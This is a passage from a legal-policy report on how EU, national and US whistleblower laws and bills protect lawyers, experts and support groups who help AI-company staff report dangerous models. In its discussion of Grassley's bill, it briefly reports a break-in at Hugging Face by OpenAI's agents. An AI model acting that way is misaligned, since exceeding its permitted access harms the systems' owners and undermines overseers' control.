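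The lawyer's position is unclear because the Directive does not specify whose work the context refers to. It defines a work-related context as work activities through which people learn of breaches and in which they could suffer retaliation for reporting them. A lawyer learns of the breach through legal practice and could lose clients over it, so the lawyer is a facilitator if legal practice counts, but not if only work for the accused organisation does.

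The union official has a stronger case because of recital 41, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Directive's purpose. It states that union and employee representatives should be protected when they have advised and supported a reporting person. Under recital 89, member states should ensure that civil society organisations do not lose funding or get blacklisted for giving confidential advice. Recitals guide courts but create no rights by themselves, so the campaign group still has no clear claim under the Directive's articles.

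The Government Accountability Project's *Raising the Floor*, an April 2026 study of all 27 national laws, takes a more generous view, citing recital 89 as protecting people who give a whistleblower legal assistance. The recital seems unlikely to cover a private lawyer, since it is about civil society organisations.

The phrase "assists in the reporting process" also leaves unclear when protection begins. If an engineer consults a researcher and then decides not to report, the engineer is not a reporting person, so the researcher may not count as a facilitator. The Government Accountability Project found that in Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Latvia and Poland, and in Belgium's public sector, protection begins only when the worker makes a formal report. In those places, a developer that discovers the consultation before the engineer reports could act against both the engineer and the researcher.

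The confidentiality requirement doesn't always prevent people from helping openly. A lawyer can sign a letter to a regulator and still keep the client's name secret. A campaign group that publicises the case would find it harder to keep the name secret.

### Relatives, colleagues and organisations

Article 4(4) also protects people connected with the whistleblower who could suffer retaliation in a work-related context, such as colleagues or relatives, even if they didn't help. Eric Thompson, whose employer fired him because of his fiancée's complaint, would easily qualify. The father who lost access to UBS's offices after his daughter complained would also have a much better argument than he had in Texas, because the Directive does not require him to be an employee.

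The same article covers legal entities that the whistleblower owns, works for or is otherwise connected with in a work-related context. If an employee of an outside evaluator reports a developer and the developer cancels the evaluator's contract, the evaluator itself should have a claim. A support group that only advises a whistleblower has no such connection with her, unless perhaps she also volunteers there.

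### What a facilitator can claim

Chapter VI of the Directive contains the protective measures, and Article 4(4) extends them to facilitators "where relevant". But some of the measures mention only reporting persons:

| Measure | Reporting person | Facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation, threats and attempts | Yes | Yes |
| Free advice and help from the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity from claims over the report, such as defamation or trade secret suits | Yes | Yes |
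| Immunity for how they obtained the information | Yes, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself | Not mentioned |
| Presumption that harm after a report was retaliation | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Interim relief and full compensation | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties for people who retaliate or bring vexatious suits | Yes | Yes |

The ban would be useful to advisers because it lists several harms that a company can inflict on someone it does not employ, including loss of business, damage to reputation, and cancelled contracts or licences. A developer that persuaded a lawyer's main client to leave could be liable, provided the lawyer qualifies as a facilitator.

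The adviser would find it hard to prove retaliation. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the person who harmed her has to prove that they had good grounds. The Directive's text doesn't extend this rule to the adviser, who may have to show why the client left. The drafting is also flawed, because Article 5 defines retaliation as harm to "the reporting person", while Article 19 forbids retaliation against everyone listed in Article 4. A court would probably still protect the facilitator, since Article 4(4) would otherwise achieve very little.

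The immunity from lawsuits covers reports and public disclosures, but not showing a researcher test results to get a second opinion. It is unclear whether the US trade secret immunity covers this. A separate EU law, the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, lets workers disclose trade secrets to their representatives when the representatives need them to do their job. That helps a union or works council, but an independent researcher would struggle to rely on it.

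The Directive does not change existing law on legal professional privilege. What the engineer tells her own lawyer therefore stays as confidential as national law makes it, and the company's privileged documents stay protected too. If she passes on a memo from the company's lawyers, neither she nor an adviser who uses the memo can count on the Directive's immunity.

### France, Germany and Ireland

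France protects organisations as well as individuals that help whistleblowers. *Loi n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (Journal officiel, 2022) defines a facilitator as any natural person, or any private non-profit legal person, who helps a whistleblower make a report or disclosure. A charity that advises AI company staff can therefore be a facilitator itself. The French definition also omits the "work-related context" requirement that makes the outside lawyer's position so uncertain under the Directive.

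The original French bill covered legal persons of every kind. *Amendement n° CL132* (Waserman, 2021) narrowed this to non-profit bodies on the advice of both Medef, the main employers' federation, and the anti-corruption group Transparency International. The Sénat then removed organisations altogether, but the final law restored the non-profits. A for-profit law firm is still outside the definition, although each of its lawyers can qualify as a natural person.

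Supporters of another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, wanted non-profits to qualify as whistleblowers themselves. They were worried for groups that pass on a concern so that the worker can stay anonymous. The law reserves whistleblower status for natural persons, so a group like Psst.org would have to rely on the protection given to facilitators.

French facilitators share most of the whistleblower's protection, including immunity from liability. A court can also impose a civil fine of up to €60,000 on anyone who brings an abusive suit against them. According to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, a technical annex to the committee's 2026 evaluation, French law covers reports of a threat to the public interest even if nobody has broken a rule. This is another advantage for AI company staff, but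 the whistleblower must act in good faith and without direct payment, and facilitators are protected only if the report meets the law's conditions.

Germany stayed closer to the Directive. Section 34 of its Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 covers individuals who confidentially support a whistleblower in a professional context. The information must also be true, or the helper must have had good reason to think so, a condition the Directive does not spell out. A lawyer who relies entirely on the engineer's account of her tests might have to show that doing so was reasonable. German law also appears to extend the presumption of retaliation to helpers.

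The Government Accountability Project lists Germany, France and Greece as countries that protect civil society organisations acting as facilitators. This seems to conflict with section 34 of the German act, which protects facilitators only if they are natural persons. A German organisation could qualify under a different part of the section, but it would need some professional connection with the whistleblower. The same study reports that Greece expressly protects the whistleblower's lawyer.

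In Ireland, where several large AI developers have offices, section 13 of the Protected Disclosures Act 2014 lets anyone who suffers harm because they or someone else made a protected disclosure sue whoever caused the harm. The claimant doesn't have to work for the company or qualify as a facilitator. An outside lawyer who loses business because of a client's report could therefore sue, even if the Directive's definition of a facilitator excludes the lawyer.

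Other countries have done less than the Directive requires. The Government Accountability Project found that about 70% of member states protect facilitators. Estonia was the only one to score zero on the Project's wider test of whether the law protects people around the whistleblower.

### What the European evaluations found

The Government Accountability Project's researchers gave Germany the lowest overall score, 10 out of 20, and Cyprus and Romania the highest, 18. They mainly assessed how countries had written their laws and did not measure how cases turned out, so a country can score well on facilitators even if no facilitator has ever won a claim there.

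The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body made up of employers, unions and civil society groups, consulted 84 organisations about how the Directive works in practice, most of them during visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, adopted in June 2026, reported that fear of retaliation and slow procedures still undermine confidence in reporting. Some of those consulted thought that involving unions and civil society groups made reporting channels more effective and independent. The committee recommended that countries consider setting up independent advisory bodies that include both.

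This is fairly weak evidence for protecting advisers. The European Economic and Social Committee collected opinions, often from organisations with an interest in a larger role, and only four of the 40 that answered its questionnaire represented business. According to its annex, the committee had already asked in 2018 for explicit protection of union representatives and a role for unions throughout the reporting process. The final Directive did not give unions that formal role.

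The European Commission, which enforces EU law, reported in 2024 that EU countries needed to improve their rules on immunity from liability and penalties for retaliation. These are two of the measures that matter most to an adviser facing a lawsuit. As of April 2026, the Commission had not followed up with any enforcement action over the content of national laws, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

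The Commission is now fully evaluating the Directive. The Directive required a report by 17 December 2025, but public consultation ran until 22 April 2026. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, warn that the outcome is "far from guaranteed". A revision could clarify the position of lawyers and support groups, but it could also weaken their existing protection.

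### How the Directive reaches AI developers

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 but did not change the date for Article 87.

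On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Companies that provide the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

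This could matter a lot to the engineer. Bullock and Arnold's imaginary company may not have broken any US law, but in Europe she could argue that it had failed in its duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Her report would then concern a breach of EU law, and the people who helped her with it could count as facilitators.

An adviser still has to check the national law, because the Directive places duties on states, and a private employer's duties come from the law each state passes. Some of those laws list the EU rules they cover individually, and may need an update before they clearly protect reports about the AI Act. The adviser should also check where the worker is employed. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but she would struggle to use French or German law against a dismissal in California. AIWI notes that US insiders may qualify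 for protection under US securities law instead.

The AI Office opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025, about eight months before Article 87 took effect. AIWI warned that until the article took effect, insiders would have no protection from retaliation for reporting AI Act violations as such, although another EU law might cover the same facts. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, with supporting documents. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask questions without learning who the person is. The Commission's description of the tool gives no figures for its use.

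The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is for people "professionally connected" to an AI provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. An evaluator under contract to the provider would qualify. A lawyer for one of the provider's engineers probably would not, since the lawyer's professional connection is to the engineer.

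Outsiders can use a separate complaints form, which Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, says is open to public interest organisations and other legal persons. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires them to identify themselves. The form also doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A campaign group therefore cannot use it to report a developer that it thinks has ignored the risk of cyberattacks.

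Most advisers in Europe are probably safest if they help the engineer prepare her report and let her submit it herself. She can stay anonymous, and their help falls within the ordinary meaning of assisting a reporting person. If she needs an organisation's support, a French non-profit currently has firmer protection than a German one.

### Reporting through a lawyer in South Korea

Since October 2018, South Korea has let workers report anonymously through a lawyer. Under its Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers, the lawyer submits the report to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, a government body.

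1. The worker gives the lawyer the evidence, proof of identity and a signed authorisation.
2. The lawyer submits the report under the lawyer's own name.
3. The commission seals the documents that identify the worker and may not open them without the worker's consent.
4. If the employer retaliates, the worker can use the sealed documents to prove who made the report.

The Korean system resembles anonymous reporting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where the lawyer also appears on the file. But the Korean authority itself holds the proof of identity under seal, so the worker doesn't have to rely on the lawyer's records if a dispute arises years later. The Korean commission also has a panel of lawyers who advise potential whistleblowers for free, so that cost doesn't deter them from using the system.

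In the best-known example, in 2019, the lawyer Bang Jung-hyun gave the commission chat messages on behalf of an anonymous client. The messages helped lead to the conviction of the singer Jung Joon-young for sex crimes. Bang became a public figure, but the client remained unnamed. The method can therefore work in a scandal that the whole country is following, though one famous case is little evidence of how well it usually works.

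The Act is less clear about protecting the lawyer. Besides whistleblowers, it protects people who give statements, testimony or materials in a resulting investigation. A lawyer who hands over a client's evidence might qualify. The Act's definition of retaliation would fit a lawyer's claim, because it includes cancelling a contract or causing other economic loss. But the provision on reporting through a lawyer deals with the client's anonymity and gives the lawyer no separate right to sue.

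The Act also covers only violations of laws on a long official list. A Korean engineer who believes a model is dangerous would need to connect the danger to a violation of one of those laws before her lawyer could use this route.

### Telling a lawyer in Britain and Australia

Under section 43D of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, what a worker tells a lawyer "in the course of obtaining legal advice" can be a protected disclosure. If a London developer such as Google DeepMind dismissed an engineer for consulting a lawyer about a dangerous model, she could bring a claim even if she had not yet reported anything. She must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law.

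A conversation with an outside researcher is much harder to protect. The engineer would normally have to show that she was not acting for personal gain, that she had already raised the matter or had good reason not to, and that it was reasonable to go to that person. As in the United States, she is better protected if a lawyer brings the researcher in. Irish law also gives more protection here, because it treats advice from a union official the same way as advice from a solicitor.

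The British rule protects only the engineer. Her lawyer has no claim if the developer retaliates, because the lawyer is not the developer's worker. The courts apply this limit to workers strictly. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that even an external job applicant could not use the whistleblowing provisions. The law also doesn't protect the lawyer for disclosing the client's privileged information.

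Britain left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive, so its law has no equivalent of the Directive's "facilitator". Baroness Kramer's Protection for Whistleblowing Bill, introduced in the House of Lords in 2022, would have replaced the present system and created an Office of the Whistleblower with power to order redress, but it did not pass. Proposals to protect people who assist a whistleblower have not become law either.

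Australia has a broad ban on retaliation. Its Corporations Act also protects an insider who tells a lawyer about a concern to get advice or representation under the Act's whistleblower rules. Advice about an ordinary pay dispute would not count. The Act covers misconduct and information about a company that indicates a danger to the public, so the insider would not necessarily have to identify a broken law.

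The ban on retaliation in section 1317AC applies to anyone who harms "another person" because they believe or suspect that somebody has made or could make a protected disclosure. The person harmed does not have to be the whistleblower. Harm includes damage to someone's reputation, business or finances. If a developer drove away a lawyer's clients because it suspected that one of its engineers had gone to a regulator, the lawyer could seek compensation. As written, this law protects an outside adviser better than the EU's does, because nobody has to decide whether the adviser is a facilitator.

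Retaliation under the Act need not involve someone's job. In 2025, the Federal Court ordered the coal company TerraCom to pay a penalty of A$7.5 million over public statements that harmed a former employee, who had alleged that it falsified coal quality results. The victim was the whistleblower, so the case did not test how the ban on retaliation applies to an adviser. The Act's immunity from lawsuits is narrower than the ban because it protects only the person who makes the disclosure. An adviser who passes on the company's secrets might still face a genuine claim over them.

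Australia's whistleblower laws, which largely exclude intelligence secrets, did not protect the lawyer Bernard Collaery from prosecution. In 2018 prosecutors charged him and his client, a former intelligence officer known as Witness K, over the disclosure that Australia had bugged East Timor's government during negotiations about oil and gas. Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence. Collaery fought the charges for four years, until a new attorney-general dropped the case in July 2022. The EU Directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place, so an adviser to staff on a developer's military projects could face prosecution even in a country that otherwise protects helpers well.

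## Whom do US AI whistleblower laws and bills protect?

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers. The leading proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would give an engineer a claim against a developer that fired her for reporting a dangerous model to the government, but it would give her lawyer no claim if the developer retaliated against the lawyer. The main state laws that already apply to AI companies don't protect the lawyer either. Some of these measures cover a technical expert who helps her, but only if the developer pays the expert for other work.

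### Who counts as a covered individual

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise discriminating against a "covered individual" for reporting certain dangers or violations. The term "includes" employees and independent contractors, both current and former.

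The bill defines an "employer" as any person engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work. A developer doesn't pay the lawyer whom one of its engineers consults, so the bill doesn't ban it from retaliating against that lawyer. The harm must also affect the terms of someone's employment, post-employment or contract work, and a lawsuit against an outside lawyer affects none of these. The definition of "employer" includes officers, employees and agents as well as companies, but only if they pay the covered individual themselves, so a manager who orders a dismissal probably isn't liable.

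The payment rule excludes many of the people who test models from outside. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that evaluation organisations often test a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer. Their researchers have no employment or contract with the developer, so Gitau and colleagues conclude that, on a plain reading, these researchers are not covered individuals in relation to the company whose conduct they want to report.

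They would have some protection against their own organisation, because the bill's definition of "employer" isn't limited to AI companies. Suppose a METR researcher tells a federal agency about a dangerous OpenAI model, and METR fires the researcher to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The researcher would have a claim against METR but not against OpenAI. A junior lawyer who reported a developer could also have a claim against their own firm, as under the False Claims Act.

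Grassley's bill defines "covered individual" with the word "includes", which may leave room for people it doesn't list. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court reasoned that a definition beginning with "includes" rather than "means" gives examples, not a complete list. The choice of "includes" looks deliberate, since the bill uses "means" to define "employer" and "AI violation". The open definition is more likely to help people whom a developer pays but who fit neither listed category, such as a research fellow on a stipend, than outside advisers. Even if a court counted the engineer's lawyer as a covered individual, the lawyer would gain little, because the developer still wouldn't be the lawyer's employer.

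### What the bill protects people for doing

A covered individual could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. But the third kind may be hard to use. Gitau and colleagues argue that no comparable statute makes the whistleblower show that the employer's response was inadequate, and that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, the developer responded to its cyberattack results by adding weak safeguards. The engineer would have to explain why those safeguards were not good enough, and she may need a technical expert to help her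 do that.

The bill protects an employee's reports to the US Attorney General, regulatory officials and agencies, law enforcement agencies, and members and committees of Congress. It also covers reports to her supervisors and to others "working for the employer" who she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. The list does not include the expert, lawyers, unions, support groups or journalists. Bullock and Arnold expect that disclosures to the media or watchdog groups would have no protection. They consider the limit sensible because a law without one might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors.

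The internal list might include an evaluator the developer brings in. OpenAI asked METR to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so METR's investigators were arguably working for OpenAI with authority to investigate. If the bill had been law, OpenAI's staff could have argued that it protected what they told METR about the incident. That argument is weaker if the evaluator is unpaid, or if staff discuss matters the developer didn't ask the evaluator to examine.

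The bill also protects "initiating, testifying in, or assisting in" an investigation or legal action, but only if an agency, the Justice Department or Congress runs it. This covers a colleague who gives evidence to a Senate committee, but may not cover one who helps the engineer draft her first letter before any official has opened an investigation. Federal employees already have protection for helping each other with complaints, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative has proposed adding something similar for AI workers.

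These words, the double back pay and the time limits for going to court come almost unchanged from the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation. Grassley's bill has no equivalent of Dodd-Frank's separate rules that let a whistleblower report anonymously through a lawyer.

### When a lawyer sends the report

The bill forbids retaliation for "any lawful act done by the covered individual" in providing information to a listed recipient. If the engineer's lawyer writes the letter and sends it to an agency, the developer could argue that the engineer herself provided no information.

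Congress has often written laws that rule out this argument. The nuclear and food safety laws do so through their request wording, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does so by covering an employee who causes information to be provided. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, complains that AI employees lack the clear protection that nuclear and aviation workers have. The nuclear and aviation laws both contain the request wording that the AI bill lacks. The omission is odder for aviation, because the bill borrows its complaint procedure from subsection (b) of the aviation law, and the request wording is in subsection (a) of the same law.

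The lawyer's letter probably counts as the engineer's own act. The law ordinarily treats what an agent does on someone's instructions as done by that person, and instructing a lawyer to write to a regulator is itself an act "in providing information". Dodd-Frank uses the same phrase and plainly covers whistleblowers who report through a lawyer. A court could still take the omission as a sign that Congress wanted something narrower. No court has decided the point, because the bill isn't law.

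The engineer can avoid the question by signing the letter or sending the agency a short message of her own, though either would identify her to the agency. If she wants to stay anonymous, her lawyer could keep a signed and dated instruction from her to show later that the report was hers. She would also need evidence that the developer knew or suspected it was hers.

She is at greater risk if the developer discovers that she has shown test results to a lawyer and fires her before anyone writes to an agency, because she has not yet told any listed recipient anything. She could argue that consulting a lawyer was the first step in providing information. The aviation law would support her because it covers a worker who "is about to provide" information, but Grassley's bill leaves out those words too.

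Under the bill, no contract can waive "the rights and remedies provided for in this section", so a non-disclosure agreement could not take away the engineer's right to report to an agency. Consulting a lawyer in confidence is not one of those rights, so the rule doesn't settle whether an agreement could forbid it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) adds that the current bills do little for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak. It cites a March report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

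### The engineer, her lawyer and her expert

Suppose the bill has become law and the engineer who ran the cyberattack tests works in a state with no useful whistleblower law. She consults a lawyer, who brings in a technical expert to explain the scores. The expert also has a small consulting contract with the developer, which is plausible because few people understand such tests. The lawyer writes to a federal agency on the engineer's behalf, and the expert joins a call to explain the results to officials. When the developer finds out, it fires the engineer, sues the lawyer for misappropriating trade secrets and ends the expert's contract.

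| | Engineer | Lawyer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer pay them for work? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are they a covered individual? | Yes, as an employee | Almost certainly not | Yes, as an independent contractor |
| What did they do that the bill protects? | Reported to an agency, if the lawyer's letter counts as hers | Nothing that gives them a claim | Gave an agency information |
| Did the developer harm their job or contract with it? | Yes | No | Yes |
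| Do they have a claim? | Probably | No | Probably |

**The engineer** would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor under the aviation law's procedure, which allows only 90 days. Her lawyer or a support group could file it for her. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue the developer in federal court and ask for a jury. The six-year limit given in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to this court stage. Unless courts read the bill more generously, an engineer who relied on the six-year limit and waited four months to complain could lose her claim.

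She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The developer would then be liable unless it proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden matters because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies doing.

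If the engineer won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. If she had earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years, she would get $1.2 million in back pay. It is less clear what she would get for lost equity, which is often a large part of what AI staff earn. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might treat the value of a private company's equity as speculative.

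**The lawyer** would have to rely on existing defences, such as the trade secret immunity for whistleblowers. But that immunity covers only disclosures about a suspected violation of law, while Grassley's bill also covers dangers that break no law. The bill calls a failure to respond to such a danger an "AI violation" but doesn't make the failure illegal. So if the letter describes only a danger that breaks no law, the developer might be barred from firing the engineer but free to sue her lawyer over the same letter. It could probably sue the engineer too, though she might argue that the suit was retaliation.

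The bill lets an engineer who wins her case recover legal fees and expert witness fees, so the developer could have to pay her lawyer for that case. The award would not cover what the lawyer spent fighting the trade secret suit.

**The expert** has a claim because of the call with officials. If the expert had only explained the scores to the engineer and her lawyer, the developer could have ended the contract without breaking the bill's ban, because neither is a listed recipient. The expert would also have no claim against the developer if only the engineer and her lawyer were paying for the work. If the developer had hired the expert through a company, the result would be uncertain, because the company would hold the contract and it is hard to describe a company as an "individual".

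An adviser with a contract like this one is therefore safer speaking to officials directly than advising the whistleblower privately. That is awkward for the whistleblower, who may want a private opinion before deciding whether to report at all. The adviser's contract with the developer probably also requires confidentiality. The bill would override that requirement for a report to an agency, but not for a private talk with the whistleblower.

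### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Two California statutes already apply to AI developers. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that are in some ways broader. None of the four laws explicitly covers people who act at an employee's request, and none gives an engineer's lawyer a legal claim.

| Law | Whom does it protect? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Would it protect the expert with a consulting contract? |
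|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees and some independent contractors | Yes | Probably, for speaking to officials |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes | No |

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California Labor Code 1102.5 the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It covers employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, or to someone at the company who has authority over them or can investigate the violation. An engineer in San Francisco could use it if her lawyer could identify a law that had been broken.

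It is stronger than the federal bill for people who have just begun to take advice, because it bars an employer from retaliating on the belief that an employee "may disclose" a violation. A developer that learns the engineer has visited a lawyer, and fires her because it expects a report to follow, could therefore be liable before she has reported anything. The section also forbids punishing an employee for being a whistleblower's relative. This gives a claim to a spouse who works at the same developer, but not to one who helps from outside.

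Section 1102.5 does not restrict an employer's action against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets or of the lawyer-client relationship. The developer could therefore argue that it fired the engineer for copying files, not for planning a report. Her lawyer can weaken that argument by taking her account of the tests first and accepting only the documents the report needs.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, fills part of the gap for dangers that break no law. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the engineer who ran the cyberattack tests but not a sales manager who saw the results. The engineer may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem,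 but her lawyer is again not listed.

The final version of SB 53 protects fewer people than the bill as first introduced, which, according to LawAI, would have covered contractors as well as employees. California's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further. It would have treated some "unpaid advisors" as employees, meaning those who help a developer manage risk. This might have covered an outside safety researcher on an advisory panel, but it would not have covered a lawyer advising the developer's staff.

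The danger must also be very large. Sayidali and colleagues summarise SB 53's threshold as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The cyberattacks that Bullock and Arnold imagine would cripple critical infrastructure but cause only tens of millions of dollars in damage, so the engineer would have to argue that a failing hospital or power grid would injure more than 50 people.

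The sales manager may have an easier argument. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's misleading account of its tests concerned such a risk, it broke state law. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a breach of its rules, but she is not one of them. Section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported the false statement, including her.

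New York's Labor Law 740 protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if they don't identify a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states in this respect, but LawAI quotes nearly the same standard from Illinois's statute. Section 740 covers employees who disclose, or threaten to disclose, the danger to a supervisor or a public body. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger. A worker could therefore lose her protection if an adviser sends a letter to a public body too early.

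New York's definition of an employee includes individual contractors who do work for the employer's business and are not employers themselves. The expert in the example might fit, since the developer pays the expert as a consultant. The engineer's lawyer doesn't fit because the lawyer works for the engineer, not the developer.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no section on retaliation. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly. Workers and their lawyers will then be able to check a company's conduct against more legal duties.

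The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has also invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies confidentially through a secure portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the laws James could enforce, including a data security statute, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and, from January, the RAISE Act. Workers' protection from retaliation still comes from laws such as section 740, not from the portal. The portal also doesn't protect a lawyer who helps with a submission.

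The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It doesn't cover genuine independent contractors, so the expert would have no claim. The Act also protects some disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, provided the supervisor makes the employer aware of them. An engineer in Chicago who raised a concern with the head of an outside evaluation team might therefore be protected, which is unusual, but this provision doesn't protect the evaluator.

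Illinois also has a frontier AI law. An adviser there should check whether it adds anything on retaliation, but the general Act applies to AI companies either way.

### Where the federal bills stand in December 2026

Grassley's bill has wide support but has not advanced. He chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which Bill Cassidy chairs. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the 22 groups that wrote to Cassidy in June 2025 to support the bill included several that advise whistleblowers, among them Psst.org, The Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project. The bill would protect these groups' clients but not the groups themselves. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

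In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered what Sayidali and colleagues call "nearly identical protections" as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. This was one of two ways Grassley has tried to bypass the committee. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors as well as employees, although the original bill already covers independent contractors. They say it still leaves out people whom the developer doesn't pay. An amendment becomes law only if Congress adopts it and keeps it in the final bill.

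In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that senators of both parties blocked a series of bills that way before leaving to campaign. Grassley's attempt also failed, and Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

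Larger AI bills could include whistleblower protection instead. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents. It would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.

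Sayidali and colleagues say the draft has its own whistleblower provisions, which they consider weaker than those in Grassley's bill. They also criticize the draft, like the current bills, for covering only people whom a company pays. If they are right, the engineer's lawyer would again have no claim, and whether the expert had one would depend on the consulting contract.

Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft because it would otherwise have had to go through as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December. Saxena does not say which piece,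 if any, kept the whistleblower provisions.

Trahan's office told Saxena that the legislation would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If the legislation had displaced SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower section, the engineer in San Francisco would have lost her protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 would probably have survived, because it applies to every employer and doesn't regulate how anyone builds a model.

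By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Two newer proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

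These descriptions cover how the three proposals would regulate models, but leave open whether any of them protects a worker who reports a danger or a person who helps her. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft could still change how staff raise concerns, because an engineer could take her test results to an official on site who might understand them without an outside expert's help. If Grassley's bill were also law, that official would probably be one of its listed recipients, so the engineer would be protected from the first conversation.

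## Should outside advisers have legal protection of their own?

There is a reasonable case for protecting outside advisers, but it has less evidence behind it than the case for protecting employees, and few people have argued the question in print. The clearest statement is one line in a list of recommendations in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, where Ganz and Koch (2026) say AI whistleblower laws should cover "those who assist or attempt to assist a whistleblower". They give no separate reason for including helpers. Koch runs AIWI, and Ganz works on AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain.

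A full argument for their recommendation needs four premises:

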